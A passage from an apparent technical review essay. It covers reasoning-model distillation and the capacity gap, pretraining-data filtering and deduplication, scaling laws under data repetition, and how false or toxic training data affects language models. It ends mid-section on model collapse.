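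GPQA depends more on knowledge than AIME does, and voting among a model's answers can't supply a fact it never learned. The questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The smallest student scores only about 9 points above that, and the teacher more than 46. A 70-billion-parameter Llama student beat the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student on GPQA (65.2 against 62.1) but did slightly worse on AIME (70.0 against 72.6), as one would expect if larger models store more facts. The two students come from different model families, so the comparison is only suggestive. Epoch AI thinks distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but it sees a similar weakness in OpenAI's "mini" models, which often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall.

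Reasoning traces pass on the teacher's way of working much more readily than its knowledge, because the same habits recur across problems. Checking a result or backing out of a dead end appears in thousands of traces on all sorts of problems, while a particular fact about enzyme kinetics may appear once or never.

### Five thousand examples from commercial models

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment with commercial teachers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter student, Llama-3.2-3B, on roughly 5,000 problems from each of GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH. One version of the student was trained only on questions and final answers, while others were also trained on a commercial model's reasoning. The scores, in percent, are averages of three runs.

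| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |

The GSM8K result probably reflects a smaller transfer of ability than it appears to. Allouah and colleagues treat it as evidence that the traces carry a lot of reusable signal beyond the final answers, but 5,000 word problems are unlikely to teach a model arithmetic from nothing. The student probably already had most of the arithmetic from pretraining and needed to learn to write out its steps before answering. Training on bare answers could not teach that, and may have taught the student to skip the steps.

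Another result in the paper supports this reading. The same student reached 58% on GSM8K after training on traces from a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. That teacher exposed its full reasoning, while commercial developers usually hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so the comparison isn't quite fair to the commercial models. Even so, the student did not need a frontier teacher for grade-school problems.

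On MATH, training on the best traces scored only 5 points higher than training on questions and answers alone. DeepSeek's smallest student had half as many parameters and scored 83.9 on a 500-problem version of this test, so size can't be the main obstacle. DeepSeek started from a different base model and used 160 times as many examples. Allouah and colleagues also cut training sequences at 2,048 tokens, which is short for a hard problem. Like the 2023 students, this one improved quickly on tasks where the base model already had nearly everything it needed, and slowly on other tasks.

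### Can a teacher be too strong?

If imitation works by building on what the student can already do, a highly capable model may be a poor teacher. Past some point, improving the teacher makes the student worse, an effect researchers call the capacity gap.

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers with many students and found no simple rule, based on size or family, for which teacher works best. An earlier paper, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), was an attempt to predict the best teacher's size from the student's. In the 2026 experiments, teachers of 671 and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than the much smaller QwQ-32B. R1 was frequently a bad match for a 3-billion-parameter student, but a 4-billion-parameter teacher could also be a bad match for a 14-billion-parameter student. Teachers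 from an unfamiliar model family also tended to do worse.

The style of a teacher's reasoning matters separately from its quality. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two versions of one 8-billion-parameter teacher, both with an average accuracy of about 59%, one of which had extra training to keep its reasoning short. Using the terser teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%. This seems to conflict with work that *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) summarises, in which small students learned better from short solutions and got sharply worse after training on even a small amount of long material. Both findings can be true, because a small model may fail to follow a very long solution and may also fail to supply steps that a terse teacher leaves out.

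One remedy is to adjust the teacher. In *TeacherGRPO*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a 3-billion-parameter teacher for correct reasoning to which its 0.5-billion-parameter student assigned high probability. With the adjusted teacher, the student's average over four reasoning tests rose from 39.2 to 45.5. In a trial on one task, training the teacher simply to match the student's probabilities reduced the teacher's accuracy from 59.2% to 43.8% within 80 steps, and the student's accuracy rose at first, then fell. Both methods require retraining the teacher, which a customer of someone else's API cannot do.

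*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) addresses how much a developer should worry about the gap when choosing a teacher. It reruns earlier experiments on mathematics and adds a missing comparison, the student's score before any distillation. In most cases distillation had made the student worse, so the earlier work had mostly been comparing how much different teachers harmed the student.

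The students in that test were Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters that their developer had already post-trained. That probably explains why their results differed from those of Llama-3.2-3B, which improved sharply on GSM8K. A model that can already reason step by step may gain nothing from another model's ordinary solutions, and further fine-tuning can disrupt what it has learned. But students trained on R1's traces outperformed the developers' own post-trained versions of the same models, presumably because R1 worked through problems in a way that those versions did not.

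Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 puzzle-like tasks on which the teachers led the students by more than 30 points on average. They also let each teacher contribute every example it solved, whereas the earlier experiments had kept only examples that both teachers solved. Distillation now usually helped. When they compared a 14-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter one, 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation worked still showed signs of a capacity gap. When they compared a teacher that reasons briefly with one that reasons at length, only 2 of 10 did. When one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's. The researchers therefore advise preferring the stronger teacher when the difference is large.

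The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The clearest cases are two tasks, Dyck Languages (closing nested brackets) and Word Sorting, and most results come from single runs on small test sets. Most of the advantage also disappeared when the researchers again restricted the data to examples that both teachers had solved. The stronger teacher had helped mainly by solving more problems, which produced more training examples.

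### A formula for the capacity gap

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the question under much tighter control. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, using the strict form of distillation. They measured each model by its average loss on unseen text, where lower is better, and fitted this formula:

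L_S = L_T + G · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T the teacher's. N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The second term stands for the student's failure to mimic the teacher, and it shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. The factor G is

G = L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁·f₁)

where L₀ is the loss the same student would have reached through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments.

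A better teacher has a lower L_T, which reduces the first term but raises G, because a better teacher is harder for the student to match. At first the reduction is larger than the increase, but beyond some point the increase is larger and the student's loss rises. That point depends on how the teacher's loss compares with L₀, so a student that learns more by itself can use a better teacher. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

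In these experiments, ordinary training always matched or overtook distillation given enough tokens or compute, because the student eventually learns as much as its capacity allows directly from the text. Distillation was worthwhile only below a threshold of tokens or compute that rises with the student's size, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. A developer that has no teacher and wants a single small model is better off training it directly.

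A developer following a commercial one is in the favourable position here, since somebody else has paid for the teacher. But the law doesn't quite describe this case, because it covers students that match the teacher's probabilities during pretraining, and a follower usually gets only the teacher's finished text.

### Weak teachers can help too

Princeton researchers Lu and Liu (2026) tested whether weak teachers can also help a student in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*. They trained 24 teachers, in four sizes from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and on six amounts of text from 10 to 300 billion tokens. Each teacher was then used to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student during the student's pretraining on 50 billion tokens. The student's loss combined the ordinary loss on the real text with a measure of its mismatch with the teacher, and the researchers tried six weightings of the two for each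 teacher-student pair.

A 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens improved the student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 1.3%, even though it was weaker than the student in every respect. A teacher that differed from the student only in its random seed improved it by 1.5%. The largest improvement, 4.3%, came from both a teacher of the student's size trained on 300 billion tokens and an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion. An 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 300 billion tokens improved accuracy by only 2.8%.

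These are relative changes to a baseline accuracy of about 40%, so the largest is less than two percentage points. With effects this small, the exact ranking of the teachers may be partly due to chance. The general pattern is more convincing because it also appears in students of other sizes and when the models predict unfamiliar kinds of text.

One explanation for how a worse model can teach a better one is that its probabilities still carry some information about plausible alternatives, while the real text corrects its mistakes. The best blends of the two fit this explanation. Weak teachers worked best when the mismatch with the teacher made up about a fifth of the loss, and stronger teachers when it made up more. The weakest teachers, which had 10 billion tokens of training and no more parameters than the student, did harm in any proportion. Busbridge and colleagues list several explanations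 for why distillation works and note that researchers have not agreed on one.

Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's loss determines how useful it is, and that its size and training length have no separate influence. Lu and Liu found the same when they tested students on the kind of text the students had trained on, but a teacher's loss did not reliably predict its usefulness on other text or on benchmarks. Since followers compete on benchmarks, the benchmark result probably matters more to them, and it means that picking a teacher still takes trial and error.

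### When examples are plentiful

In post-training, the value of a teacher depends on how many good examples the student already has. Liu and colleagues tested between 10,000 and 939,000 examples. With 10,000, distillation beat ordinary fine-tuning by up to 5 points. The advantage held below about 80,000 examples and then faded. At 150,000, the 8-billion-parameter student did better without the teacher.

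The teacher had learned from the same examples as the student, so it could add almost nothing when the student trained on the full set. The mismatch between the two models started low and never fell further. This is why using a teacher with broader training helped when changing the method did not. Distillation also beat fine-tuning on three specialised tasks, including translation between Assamese and English, with only about a thousand training examples for each.

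Developers without a large collection of expert-written answers gain the most from distillation, provided the teacher can supply something the available examples lack. A developer that already has such a collection would gain little from a teacher that adds nothing to it.

### When a student can pass its teacher

Gudibande and colleagues thought that imitation was "roughly upper-bounded" by the teacher's ability. That is a fair rule for a student that learns only from its teacher, but a student with another source of information can do better. Lu and Liu's larger students surpassed their weak teachers because they also learned from real text. The ceiling is not absolute even under strict imitation. Some of the students that Busbridge and colleagues trained reached a lower loss than their teachers, even though they had only the teachers' probabilities to match. The fitted formula does not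 allow for this, since its second term is never negative.

Discarding the teacher's wrong answers also helps, but to solve problems the teacher never solves, the student has to search, usually through reinforcement learning. R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME during reinforcement learning, without a teacher's reasoning traces to imitate. DeepSeek left reinforcement learning out of its distilled students' training to show what distillation alone could do, and said that adding it could substantially improve them.

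The order of distillation and reinforcement learning seems to matter for small models. DeepSeek's early attempts to apply reinforcement learning directly to models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve their AIME scores, because the models became repetitive as their answers grew longer. A later attempt succeeded with a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3%. A distilled student of the same size scored 55.5%, so it would start reinforcement learning from a much higher score.

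A teacher model that writes the practice problems can limit what a student learns, even when the student works out its own solutions. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes physics training in which a frontier model wrote the problems and the student practised on them. The student developed its own reasoning, which may take it further than copying traces that don't suit what it knows. But it could learn only what the problems covered, and the teacher's knowledge of physics limited what they could cover. To get past that limit, a developer needs problems from another source and a reliable way to check the answers.

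## Does pretraining data have to be clean?

If a model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, as Gudibande and colleagues argued, the quality of the pretraining text should matter a great deal. That text is mostly web pages, and a crawl of the web contains a lot of spam, menus and copied text. Developers therefore discard most of a crawl before training, which produces clearly better models for a given amount of compute. Yet three Stanford researchers reported in May 2026 that large models trained for long enough did best on unfiltered web text. The two findings are compatible because filtering reduces the compute needed to train a good model but leaves less text to train on, and a developer may be short of either compute or text.

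### How developers filter the web

Most public datasets start from Common Crawl, an archive of website snapshots that has been growing since 2007. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turned everything the archive had collected before 2023 into a pool of 240 trillion tokens. Researchers can compare filters by training the same model on what each one keeps.

The first step is to extract the text from each web page's code. Common Crawl supplies extracted text, but that text is full of menus and boilerplate. Better extraction tools raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's CORE score from 20.7 to about 24. CORE averages results on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

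The text is next filtered with simple rules, like those used to make the well-known web dataset RefinedWeb. One rule uses a small classifier to keep only pages that are probably in English. Another drops pages that repeat the same lines or phrases too often. A third drops pages where very common words, such as "the", "of" and "with", appear fewer than twice, because ordinary English nearly always contains these words but lists of keywords often don't. Only 13% of the raw text passed all the RefinedWeb rules in a sample of the 240-trillion-token pool taken for *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026).

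The effect of filtering rules is hard to guess. The older dataset C4 dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark and every page that contained a curly bracket. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found that the punctuation rule improved results on a common-sense test more than any other single C4 rule, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. The other rules combined did better and removed only about 7%. The researchers trained more than 70 models to settle questions like this.

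Developers also remove duplicates. Comparing every page with every other would take far too long, so Penedo and colleagues used a shortcut called MinHash. It breaks a page into all its runs of five consecutive words, converts each run into a pseudo-random number and records the smallest. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals the share s of their combined runs that appears in both. The researchers repeated this with 112 different conversions, arranged in 14 groups of eight, and treated two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in any group. The chance of that is

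1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which is about 5% for pages that share half their runs, 77% for pages that share three quarters, and over 99.9% for pages that share nine tenths.

More deduplication was not always better. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, starting from the newest, they lost up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones, and the resulting model was hardly better than one trained without deduplication. They then trained separate models on the kept and removed parts of a 2013 snapshot. The model trained on the removed text did better, and the kept text had more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages probably stay online and get copied, so a page that turns up only once in ten years of crawls is often junk. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and worked much better. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and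 colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in another dataset, where a 7-billion-parameter model's CORE score fell from 44.4 to 41.7 after deduplication across the whole collection.

The strictest step is usually a quality classifier. *TBDFiltering* (2026) notes that many such classifiers learn from a larger model's ratings, but Li and colleagues used a simpler one, fastText, which looks only at words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, and half were examples of good text from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The top-scoring 10% of their RefinedWeb-style text became DCLM-Baseline, a public dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens. In the Stanford sample, the same pipeline kept 2.1% of the raw text.

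The choice of good examples mattered a great deal. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.7 on CORE when the examples came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they came from OpenHermes and Reddit. OpenHermes is synthetic data, so the quality of even this collection of ordinary web pages depends partly on text that other models wrote.

### What filtering buys at a fixed budget

In the DataComp-LM tests, a 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 27.5 after training on RefinedWeb-style text and 30.2 when the fastText classifier had filtered that text further. Both versions used the same compute. Having a language model judge whether each page was helpful gave 28.6, and ranking pages by how many others link to them gave 26.1, which was worse than no further filtering.

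Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM-Baseline with some code and mathematics. It scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much compute to train. The two models differ in more than their data, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of data than the tests that held everything else fixed. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the score, because removing passages that overlapped with MMLU from a smaller run's training data did not lower that run's score.

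The same group found that filters ranked in nearly the same order at small and large scales. Across ten datasets, scores on 3-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.98 with scores on 7-billion-parameter models, so developing a filter takes little compute. However, every run in this comparison used about 20 tokens per parameter and had plenty of text to draw on, so tests like these can't show what happens when the good text runs out.

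More recent work confirms the benefit but changes the explanation for it. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, 2026) trained 350-million-parameter models on web text that a classifier had filtered to different degrees. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on grade-school science questions. But with most choices of the classifier's good examples, strict filtering eventually made the models worse at predicting those examples. They should have become better at it if filtering helped because the kept pages resemble the good examples, as most people assume.

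The reason lies in what a classifier scores. If p_good(x) is how common a page x is among the good examples and p_web(x) is how common it is on the web, an ideal classifier gives the page a score of

s(x) = p_good(x) / [p_good(x) + p_web(x)]

Suppose recipes make up 5% of the good examples and 4% of the web, while mathematical proofs make up 0.5% of the good examples and 0.05% of the web. Recipes are ten times as common as proofs among the good examples, but they score only 0.56, while proofs score 0.91. The filter gives higher scores to text that is rare on the web relative to its share of the good examples.

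A modest set of good examples may be more useful for deciding which text to discard than as training text. Nait Saada and colleagues built a large "good" dataset from the top 20% of a web collection, used it to train a second classifier, and kept only the top 1% that this classifier selected. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for one trained directly on the large dataset. This is a single experiment, and the "good" dataset was itself filtered web text rather than expert writing.

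### When the good text runs out

A model with one trillion parameters needs 20 trillion training tokens under the older rule of 20 tokens per parameter. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion. A developer can make up the difference by loosening the filter or by training on the same text for several epochs (complete passes over the dataset).

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out what repetition is worth. Four passes cost almost nothing. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that saw 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens once. The researchers fitted a formula for the effective amount of data, D′, meaning the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

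D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. R* is a constant estimated at about 15. The table applies the formula to DCLM-Baseline.

| Passes | Tokens processed (trillions) | Worth in fresh tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 15.2 | 14.1 |
| 6 | 22.8 | 20.0 |
| 16 | 60.8 | 39.8 |
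| 40 | 152 | 56.6 |

Six passes would therefore supply the 20 trillion tokens. The model would still do somewhat worse than one trained on fresh text, because the full law also discounts parameters beyond what the unique text can support, and 3.8 trillion tokens support only about 190 billion. The shortage is much worse at 600 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Mohri and colleagues take from DeepSeek V4 as modern practice. A trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token would then need 600 trillion tokens. Under the formula, DCLM-Baseline is worth at most about 61 trillion, however often a developer repeats it.

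These figures come from models of up to 9 billion parameters trained on C4, which is already fairly clean. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that replacing up to half the text with code did not hurt performance on language tasks. They recommended filtering only noisy datasets when text is scarce.

Fang and colleagues tested whether a small, strictly filtered dataset is still better when the model has to reread it. They trained a 12.6-billion-parameter model on 252 billion tokens, either as one pass over RefinedWeb text or as ten passes over a tenth as much DCLM-Baseline. With the usual settings, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline gave a CORE score of 48.9, compared with 55.0 for a single pass. Doubling the weight decay, which continually shrinks a model's parameters and so discourages memorising, raised the ten-pass score to 52.3, enough to beat the single pass over RefinedWeb.

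Fang and colleagues expect the result to reverse when text is much scarcer than compute, and Goyal, Maini and colleagues had already observed such a reversal in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024). They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images to captions, using a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. A popular filter kept about 10% of the pairs. After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data was 7.5 percentage points more accurate. Beyond about 450 million, the model trained on unfiltered data was more accurate. By then, the first model had trained on each filtered pair about 35 times, while the second had trained on each unfiltered pair three or four times. Language models learn differently, so the reversal may come at a different point, but the pattern fits what Muennighoff and colleagues found for text.

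Work on text from 2026 supports the same conclusion. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that training on the top tenth of documents by quality overtook training on a smaller dataset as training went on and the model gained less from the smaller one. It concluded that when good text is scarce, a broader filter is better than too much repetition. *InfoLaw* (2026) found that ordinary scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and training data, become unreliable when developers repeat their best text more than the rest. Developers therefore can't find the right filter for a large run simply by extrapolating from small ones.

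Fang and colleagues got better models by repeating the best documents several times and including weaker ones once or not at all. The public datasets already contain some unplanned repetition. When the researchers built DCLM-Baseline from 20 times as much of the crawl, the share of near-duplicates rose from 33% to 83%.

Developers can also get more out of the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained larger models with repeated passes over the data and stronger weight decay, then averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that this recipe, given unlimited compute, could match their baseline with about a fifth as much text. Distilling the group of models into a single model an eighth of its size kept most of the benefit of averaging. Their main experiments used only 200 million tokens, although they predict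 a similar saving at larger scales. A developer with spare compute can thus make up for missing data by distilling from its own models.

### Putting quality into the formula

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, tried to state the value of clean text as a number. They added a quality term to the standard scaling law:

L(N, D, Q) = A / N^α + B / (D^β · Q^γ) + E

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Q is the share of documents left undamaged, from near 0 to 1. A, B, E and the exponents are fitted constants. The researchers took between 100 million and 10 billion tokens of C4, damaged up to half the documents by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones, and trained a small model on the data for a single pass.

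For this English text, β came out at about 0.396 and γ at about 0.401. Subramanyam and colleagues stress that γ is well below 1, and read it as a sign that models tolerate noise better than simple theories predict. But γ alone doesn't give the value of the damaged text. The quality term can be rewritten as

D^β · Q^γ = (D · Q^(γ/β))^β

and γ/β is almost exactly 1. A collection with half its documents damaged is therefore worth about half as much clean text. In other words, the damaged documents were worth roughly nothing, but they did no harm beyond using up compute. In a translation experiment with a different kind of damage, the same calculation gives about 62%, so the damaged examples there still had some value.

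If this holds more widely, a perfect filter would halve the cost of training without changing the loss. A developer with plenty of text could spend the savings on training with more clean documents and get a better model, while one with no more text would only save money. Real filters also throw away some useful pages, which hurts a developer who has no text to replace them.

### The case for no filter at all

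Mohri and colleagues set out to test the extreme case of a developer with a fixed supply of text and as much compute as it wants. They define the value of a dataset D as the lowest loss that anyone could reach with it:

L*(D) = min over M and N of ℓ(A(D, M, N))

A is the training procedure, M the number of parameters, N the number of training steps and ℓ the loss on test text. In practice the researchers increased M and N until the loss stopped improving or they ran out of compute. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the DataComp-LM pool, and tuned weight decay to reduce the damage from repeating data.

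In the main experiment, they applied five filters to the smallest sample. Three were individual RefinedWeb rules.

| Filter | Share of text kept | Tokens left (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 |
| Common-word rule only | 50.4% | 338 |
| Repetition rule only | 45.3% | 304 |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 |
| RefinedWeb | 13% | 87 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 |

The 15-million-parameter model did worse on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions, even after 100 billion training tokens. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. The best result came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text.

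This is more surprising because the test text was clean and mostly English. It came from C4, from an educational web dataset and from a collection of synthetic textbook-style writing. The language rule would have rejected more than 70% of the unfiltered sample, yet models trained on that sample became better at predicting clean English than models trained only on English.

Much of the advantage probably comes from having more distinct text. DCLM-Baseline had just 14 million tokens in this experiment, so a training run of 11 billion tokens would repeat it almost 800 times. Muennighoff and colleagues found that further repetition adds very little long before that point. To address this, Mohri and colleagues also tested 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb version had. It still lost to the unfiltered text, but it had less than a sixth as many tokens. The study therefore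 shows that a bad page the model hasn't seen can be better than a good one it has seen hundreds of times, but not that bad pages are as good as good ones.

The choice of test may also favour unfiltered text. Mohri and colleagues relied mainly on loss, which varies smoothly and gives a clear signal on small models. On three easy benchmarks, the Stanford models showed roughly the same trends, but with much more noise. Nait Saada and colleagues found that strict filtering can raise benchmark scores while making loss on a broad reference set worse, so the advantage of filtering might well last longer on benchmarks.

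### Adding junk on purpose

The researchers then invented a vocabulary of 10,000 random strings of letters and added documents made entirely of them to the sample. Small models performed worse, but the larger the model was, the closer its results came to those it got with the original sample.

In another version, the researchers added real web documents with their words shuffled, up to eight times as much as the original text. A 15-million-parameter model never recovered. A 330-million-parameter model overtook its results on the original sample after about 11 billion training tokens, except in the most extreme case, where it was still improving when the researchers stopped. The shuffled documents were new to the model, which probably explains the gain. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so the model can learn that the two words are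 connected.

Mohri and colleagues explain the role of size with a much simpler model, a linear one that predicts an output y from an input x by multiplying x by a matrix. The rank r of the matrix limits how many independent patterns it can hold. Suppose the data comes from several tasks, some useful and some junk, whose inputs never overlap. The lowest error the model can reach is then

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise

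Each σ value measures how much a pattern adds to the error when the model leaves it out, so the model always drops the patterns with the smallest values. Suppose two useful patterns have σ² of 4 and 1, and a junk pattern has σ² of 9. A rank-2 model fits the junk and the larger useful pattern but misses the smaller one. Filtering out the junk lets it fit both useful patterns. A rank-3 model can already fit all three, so filtering doesn't help it.

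This argument matches the experiments, but it assumes that the model can recognize junk from its input. The model trained on extra shuffled text lost its advantage at the first word of a document, where nothing yet indicates whether the rest is scrambled. A false statement in otherwise normal prose is even harder to recognize, because the context may never reveal that it is false. The argument also assumes unlimited data, and a large network in real training may not find the best solution.

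*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that size alone doesn't make a model good at ignoring noise. Guo and colleagues replaced some of the training text with random tokens, and gave some models a short warm-up beforehand on artificial sequences with a hidden structure. With 15% noise, a 1-billion-parameter model with the warm-up needed 49% less natural text to reach the final loss of one without it. Models without the warm-up tended to use noisy tokens to predict other noisy tokens, while models with it gradually did so less. Unlike the Stanford group, Guo and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed, so every noisy sequence replaced a real one.

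### How far away is the crossover?

Nobody can yet test the no-filter result on all of Common Crawl, so Mohri and colleagues measured how the crossover, the point where unfiltered text overtakes RefinedWeb, moves as the pool grows. For a 1-billion-parameter model, it came after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. A pool 15 times as large therefore required roughly 150 times as much training. An 80-million-parameter model reached the crossover on the smallest pool but not the largest. Bigger models needed far fewer passes, so a developer has to enlarge the model along with the pool.

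The researchers extended this trend to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes over the pool. Both put the crossover near 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the 2025 figure they give for frontier pretraining (5 × 10^26 FLOP). They cite a forecast of 10^29 FLOP runs by 2030, which would still be ten times too small. At the growth rate this forecast implies, training runs would reach the crossover around 2032.

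The agreement between the two methods is only limited reassurance, because they imply very different training runs. At six FLOP per parameter per token, 10^30 FLOP and four passes imply a model with about 170 trillion parameters. At 600 tokens per parameter, the same compute implies about 17 trillion parameters and more than 40 passes. Both models are far beyond the 7-billion-parameter limit of the experiments. The full pool is also 24,000 times larger than the largest one the researchers tested, while the tested pools span only a 15-fold range. The fitted lines are very straight within that range, but a small error in the slope could move the crossover by a factor of ten or more.

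Several other things could also move the crossover. The full crawl has many more duplicates than a small random sample, so some of its 240 trillion tokens are repeats, though Mohri and colleagues doubt that this changes their conclusion. The crawl also ends before 2023 and probably contains little AI-written text, whose effect in later crawls is unknown. The projection compares unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb and includes no synthetic data. If a developer adds good synthetic text to the filtered data, the crossover may come later because the data takes longer to exhaust.

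For now, filtering still helps, and the main studies largely agree on how strict it should be. A strict filter works best when a model will see each page only once or a few times. At around ten passes, it can still work best if the developer adjusts the training settings. After dozens of passes, looser filters do better, and with enough repetition it may be best not to filter at all. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) says that data is now becoming the constraint on training, which would push the largest developers towards looser filters first.

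Strict filtering is therefore most useful to developers with less compute, usually followers, and much of it is available to them free. Li et al. and Penedo et al. released their datasets and the code that produced them, so a follower can start with trillions of filtered tokens without building its own filter. Leading companies may have better, secret filters. But as their training runs grow, they will gain less from discarding pages and more from finding text that the public crawl lacks.

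## Which flaws in training data do lasting damage?

Large models can learn to ignore random junk, but a false sentence in good English is harder to ignore. Mohri and colleagues expect a model that trains on enough sentences like "The capital of France is Copenhagen" to learn the wrong capital. The extra capacity that helps a bigger model cope with junk doesn't help it decide which of two conflicting answers is true.

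### False answers and the majority vote

In an appendix, Mohri and colleagues treat a large, well-trained model as if it took a weighted vote among its training examples:

P(y | x) = [sum of s(x, xᵢ) over examples with answer y] / [sum of s(x, xᵢ) over all examples]

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible answer, and s measures how similar the context of training example i is to x. If 93 of 100 equally similar documents give the right answer, the model assigns that answer a 93% probability. Random strings resemble no real question, so they have almost no effect on these probabilities.

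The same picture gives the value of a filter. The loss on a question falls by

−log [p + (1 − p) · k_wrong / k_right]

where p is the share of the vote that was right before filtering, and k_wrong and k_right are the fractions of wrong and right documents that the filter keeps. A filter helps only if it keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong documents than of the right ones.

To estimate p, the researchers searched Common Crawl for keywords from MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each document supported the correct answer. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. Medical genetics had the worst ratio of the four subjects they list, at 2.80 to 0.23, and they found no contradicting documents for world religions.

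With the astronomy figures, p is about 0.94, so even a perfect filter would lower the loss by only 0.07. A filter that doesn't check the astronomy would raise the loss by 0.06 if it happened to keep 10% of the right documents and 20% of the wrong ones. If half the documents were wrong, a perfect filter would lower the loss by 0.69.

The study was very brief, and exam subjects with rare keywords are a favourable case. It did not cover topics where people deliberately spread falsehoods or copy a popular myth from one another, and the wrong answer could win the vote on those topics.

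A student model that learns from one teacher's answers may be worse off than one that learns from the web. Many people wrote the web, and their mistakes partly cancel out, but a single teacher tends to repeat its own. The same reasoning suggests that, in reasoning traces, a method the teacher gets wrong every time does more damage than an occasional arithmetic slip, because the data contains thousands of correct sums to offset the slip but no correct examples of the method.

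Toxic text is a different case, because an insult is usually not a wrong answer to a question. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) argues for keeping some of it. According to Mohri and colleagues' summary, pretraining on toxic text gives a model better internal representations, which make toxic behaviour easier to remove in post-training. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe toxicity in such a model as less entangled with other features. A model that had seen little toxic text might, for example, fail to separate it from ordinary slang or anger, so suppressing toxicity would also damage the model's handling of those. The benefit depends on the developer removing the toxic behaviour afterwards.

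### Training on the last model's output

Critics of synthetic data often cite model collapse, in which models get worse as each generation trains on text from earlier ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) attributes this mainly to random sampling error.

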